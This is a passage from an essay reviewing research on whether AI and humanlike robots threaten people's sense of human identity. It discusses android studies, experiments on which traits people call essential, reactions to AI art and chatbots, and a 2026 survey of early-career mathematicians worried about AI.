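Both American studies covered a single country, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Some researchers have suggested that East Asian cultures are more tolerant of things that cross category boundaries, which would make androids less disturbing there. But Ferrari and colleagues report that when researchers in Japan showed people humanoids and androids, the results were much like the Italian ones. Yogeeswaran and colleagues cite studies in which Japanese participants disliked androids more than Americans or Australians did, and another that found few differences between Japanese and American attitudes. These comparisons give no good reason to think that only Westerners feel threatened. They also mostly concern robots' appearance, so they can't show whether people in different cultures would react differently to superior intelligence.

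### Machines with powers no human has

A few experiments have tested people's reactions to machines with abilities beyond any human's. In two online experiments by Grundke, with 335 and 536 participants, people found mind-reading robots eerie. They were less averse to robots that could read emotions, which humans can also do. But finding a robot eerie is different from feeling that it threatens one's identity, since someone might dislike a mind-reading robot simply because she wants to keep her thoughts private.

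Other research suggests that a machine can be too superior to threaten people's view of humanity. *AI induced dehumanization* examines how humanlike machines affect the way people see one another. According to PsyPost's description of the experiments, participants regarded people as less human, meaning more mechanical or more like animals, after seeing an emotional, dancing robot with roughly human abilities. But when the robot supposedly had infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray vision, seeing it dance made participants regard people as more human.

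This fits the idea that similarity blurs the boundary. A machine that is clearly unlike people may leave their self-image unchanged, or even improve it. But far more people have based their self-respect on their reason than on their eyesight. A machine with superhuman reason that also talks like a friend would be both extremely capable and very familiar, which is closer to the android that beat people at chess than to a robot with X-ray eyes.

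### What people call essential

In experiments published in 2023, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested the habit Turing had noticed, of redrawing the line between humans and machines when a machine crosses it. They listed twenty human traits (Simmons, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, 2023). AI seemed to share ten of them, such as using language, using logic and remembering things. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, seemed distinctive to humans. A survey of 200 people confirmed that they saw a much larger gap between humans and AI on the second ten.

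About 800 people then read an article, with half reading about the AI revolution and half about the remarkable abilities of trees, and rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential. Santoro and Monin found the same effect in further experiments, and merely mentioning progress in AI was enough to produce it. Their five studies had 5,111 participants in total.

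The researchers had also expected participants to play down the traits that humans share with AI, but participants didn't. Those who learned that machines were good at logic still rated logic as just as essential to being human. They valued love more without valuing reason less, which suggests that many people already accept that a trait can be essential to humans without being unique to them.

The ratings don't show that anyone was upset. A woman who reads about Paris and then describes her own town may mention how quiet it is because the article made her think of the difference, without feeling that Paris threatens her town. Santoro and Monin's list is also out of date. Someone who jokes with a chatbot every evening may no longer think that only humans have a sense of humour.

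Judgements about art seem to shift in a similar way. *Moving the Goal Posts* reports that after ChatGPT's release, people in Reddit art forums and critics on the website Artnet gave more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI. Much else changed in those months, so the timing alone proves little. But in a preregistered experiment, people who first judged an AI-made sculpture also gave such criteria more weight when they then judged a human-made one.

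In *Defending humankind* (2023), people liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as made by AI, especially if they believed that only humans can be creative. This is evidence of defensiveness, because only the label changed and it had the largest effect on people whose belief AI art challenges. But people can care about how an artwork was made without feeling threatened. For example, someone might value a drawing more after learning that a child spent all afternoon on it.

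### Talking to chatbots

Most people now meet AI as something they can talk to, not as an android in a video. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) studied how exposure to ChatGPT affects people's view of the human mind. According to *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, an account by the developmental psychologist pilyoung, participants came to question whether human minds are unique in what they can do and in their capacity to feel. If so, the capacity to feel may not set humans apart as securely as Santoro and Monin's participants supposed. But people can doubt that a capacity is unique to humans without doubting that they have it.

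*LLMorphism (2026)* describes the belief that human thought works like a language model. Someone who holds it might conclude that when she talks, she is only predicting the next word. Altman was joking when he tweeted that he too was a stochastic parrot, but some people may sincerely believe this about themselves. The paper predicts that people who hold the belief more strongly will see human expertise as less distinctive and human workers as easier to replace, but it doesn't test these predictions. If they are right, chatbots could change how people see themselves without making them feel threatened, because someone who sincerely thinks she is a language model would see no distinction between herself and the machine to defend.

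Other recent experiments measure something narrower or broader than a threat to human identity. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening (2025)* asked people to imagine a colleague or ChatGPT helping them at work, sometimes at their request and sometimes unprompted. The comparison with a colleague is useful because people may resent unrequested help whoever gives it. But the experiment measures a threat to a worker's view of herself, and she could feel incompetent beside a colleague or a machine without worrying about humanity.

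*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI (2025)* reports four experiments in which people saw AI as more harmful when it was more autonomous, similar to the 2017 results on disobedient robots. But greater autonomy didn't increase their support for policies to restrict AI. The measures combined realistic and symbolic threats, so the results can't show how much of the perceived harm had to do with human identity.

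### The young mathematicians

Mathematicians already face machines that rival them at what they do best. On 29 October 2026, three graduate students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published the survey *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. It collected answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary jobs after their doctorates) at nearly 60 institutions. Almost everyone answered before 6 October, more than six weeks before Alpöge released the Riemann proof.

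Many of the survey's questions were about careers. According to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career*, 69.9% of those who answered thought they were less likely to stay in academic mathematics than a few months earlier. About 76% expected AI to make it harder to get a post that could become permanent, and only 7% expected it to make this easier.

Losing work to AI is a realistic threat. In DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), one respondent considers whether a university would rather pay a postdoc $40,000 a year or give a professor $2,000 worth of AI. A young mathematician who worries about that choice may expect to be out of work without having any doubts about who she is.

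*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports that 77% of survey respondents felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated. If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents would be very unhappy and 6 would be very happy. But mathematicians are also unhappy when a human rival solves their problem first, so we would need to compare the two reactions to know how much of the unhappiness is due to AI.

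The answers most relevant to identity were about why people became mathematicians. DeepTech reports that the most common reasons were to understand a subject deeply and to create or appreciate beauty, with solving problems third. Being cleverer than everything else wasn't among these top reasons, so a machine that proved theorems faster would not obviously take away what they loved.

Yet more than half said they would leave if the only work left were to digest and explain AI's proofs, even though this would give people who love understanding plenty to understand. Some doubted that anyone would pay them for it and expected AI to take over the explaining too. Another compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is sound, but someone who has never touched the rock in the valley below won't really know why the bridge has to be there. This is close to Gamburd's complaint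 about proofs that give certainty without understanding.

The bridge comparison suggests that some mathematicians want to find their own way to the understanding. Someone who has spent years learning to do that may not be consoled when a machine gives them the same understanding. Woodruff told Scientific American about a young mathematician who felt useless. Feeling useless goes well beyond worrying about salaries, and it is what we would expect if a machine had undermined the description under which a person valued herself.

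It still describes her as a mathematician, not as a human being. The survey covered careers, motivation and the use of AI, so it doesn't show whether anyone felt less human. A mathematician who feels useless at work may still have a daughter who needs her. But few people would say that being human is what motivates them, and if machines undermined enough of the narrower descriptions that people do live by, being human might not be much comfort.

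The sample is another problem, because participation was voluntary and most respondents were in the United States. People who were upset about AI had more reason to fill in the questionnaire than people who had hardly thought about it. The questions also asked about changes over a few extraordinary months. Romero, who finds the results profoundly sad, admits that feelings were changing by the week and that students might be more hopeful later.

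By contrast, a journalist who interviewed mathematicians in the summer for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* was surprised that many were optimistic. The journalist spoke to more than 20 of them in Philadelphia, from incoming graduate students to prominent professors. These interviews are no more representative than the survey, and some of AI's biggest results came afterwards. But the interviews show that some mathematicians didn't despair after seeing AI solve famous problems.

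Some people are already trying to change what it means to be a mathematician. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that the profession give up its "ownership culture", in which people earn their standing by proving theorems first, and value understanding, judgement and communication instead. Departments would hire people partly on the basis of talks, discussions and mentoring. Santoro and Monin observed this sort of redefinition, but here it is more than an excuse, since most of the survey's respondents had chosen mathematics for understanding or beauty.

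Respondents were still suspicious of such advice. One said that a future of digesting AI's proofs appealed mainly to technology companies and to professors whose own jobs were safe. Etingof and Gerovitch want mathematicians to do much more than digest proofs, so the remark doesn't refute them. But it explains why a new self-conception may be easier to recommend than to adopt, since a student can't live as a guardian of mathematical understanding unless somebody employs her as one.

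### Feeling threatened and being threatened

People may feel threatened without being threatened, or the reverse. A man who agrees that robots threaten human uniqueness might only be making a prediction, and it may trouble him no more than predicting that a new office block will be taller than the cathedral. He could also be right without having changed himself, since uniqueness depends on what else exists.

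In the dependence scenario, by contrast, people who let machines make all their important decisions might be comfortable and well looked after, and they would probably score low on a questionnaire about threats to human identity. Their answers would be sincere, but they would still have lost the power to run their own lives. So neither low nor high scores can show whether people have kept that power.

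Feelings are much better evidence of a threat when the identity in question is a person's self-conception. How a person feels partly determines whether she can value herself as a mathematician, but not whether she still belongs to her species. If she can no longer value herself that way, the loss is real even if her reasons are poor. A rating on a seven-point scale after a four-minute video can't establish such a loss. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years and record what they did as well as what they said.

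Single exposures may exaggerate the effect. Ferrari and colleagues mention a study in which 24 people met a Geminoid android in person, and 45 of the 70 recorded comments included some positive feelings. Yogeeswaran and colleagues note from their earlier work that people can get used to an android's strange appearance after a few meetings. Santoro and Monin ask whether people will also get used to progress in AI, or will keep looking for new ways to distinguish themselves from machines. Getting used to an android is probably easier, because its abilities stay the same from one meeting to the next. The systems the young mathematicians were trying to get used to had improved by the time they returned the questionnaire.
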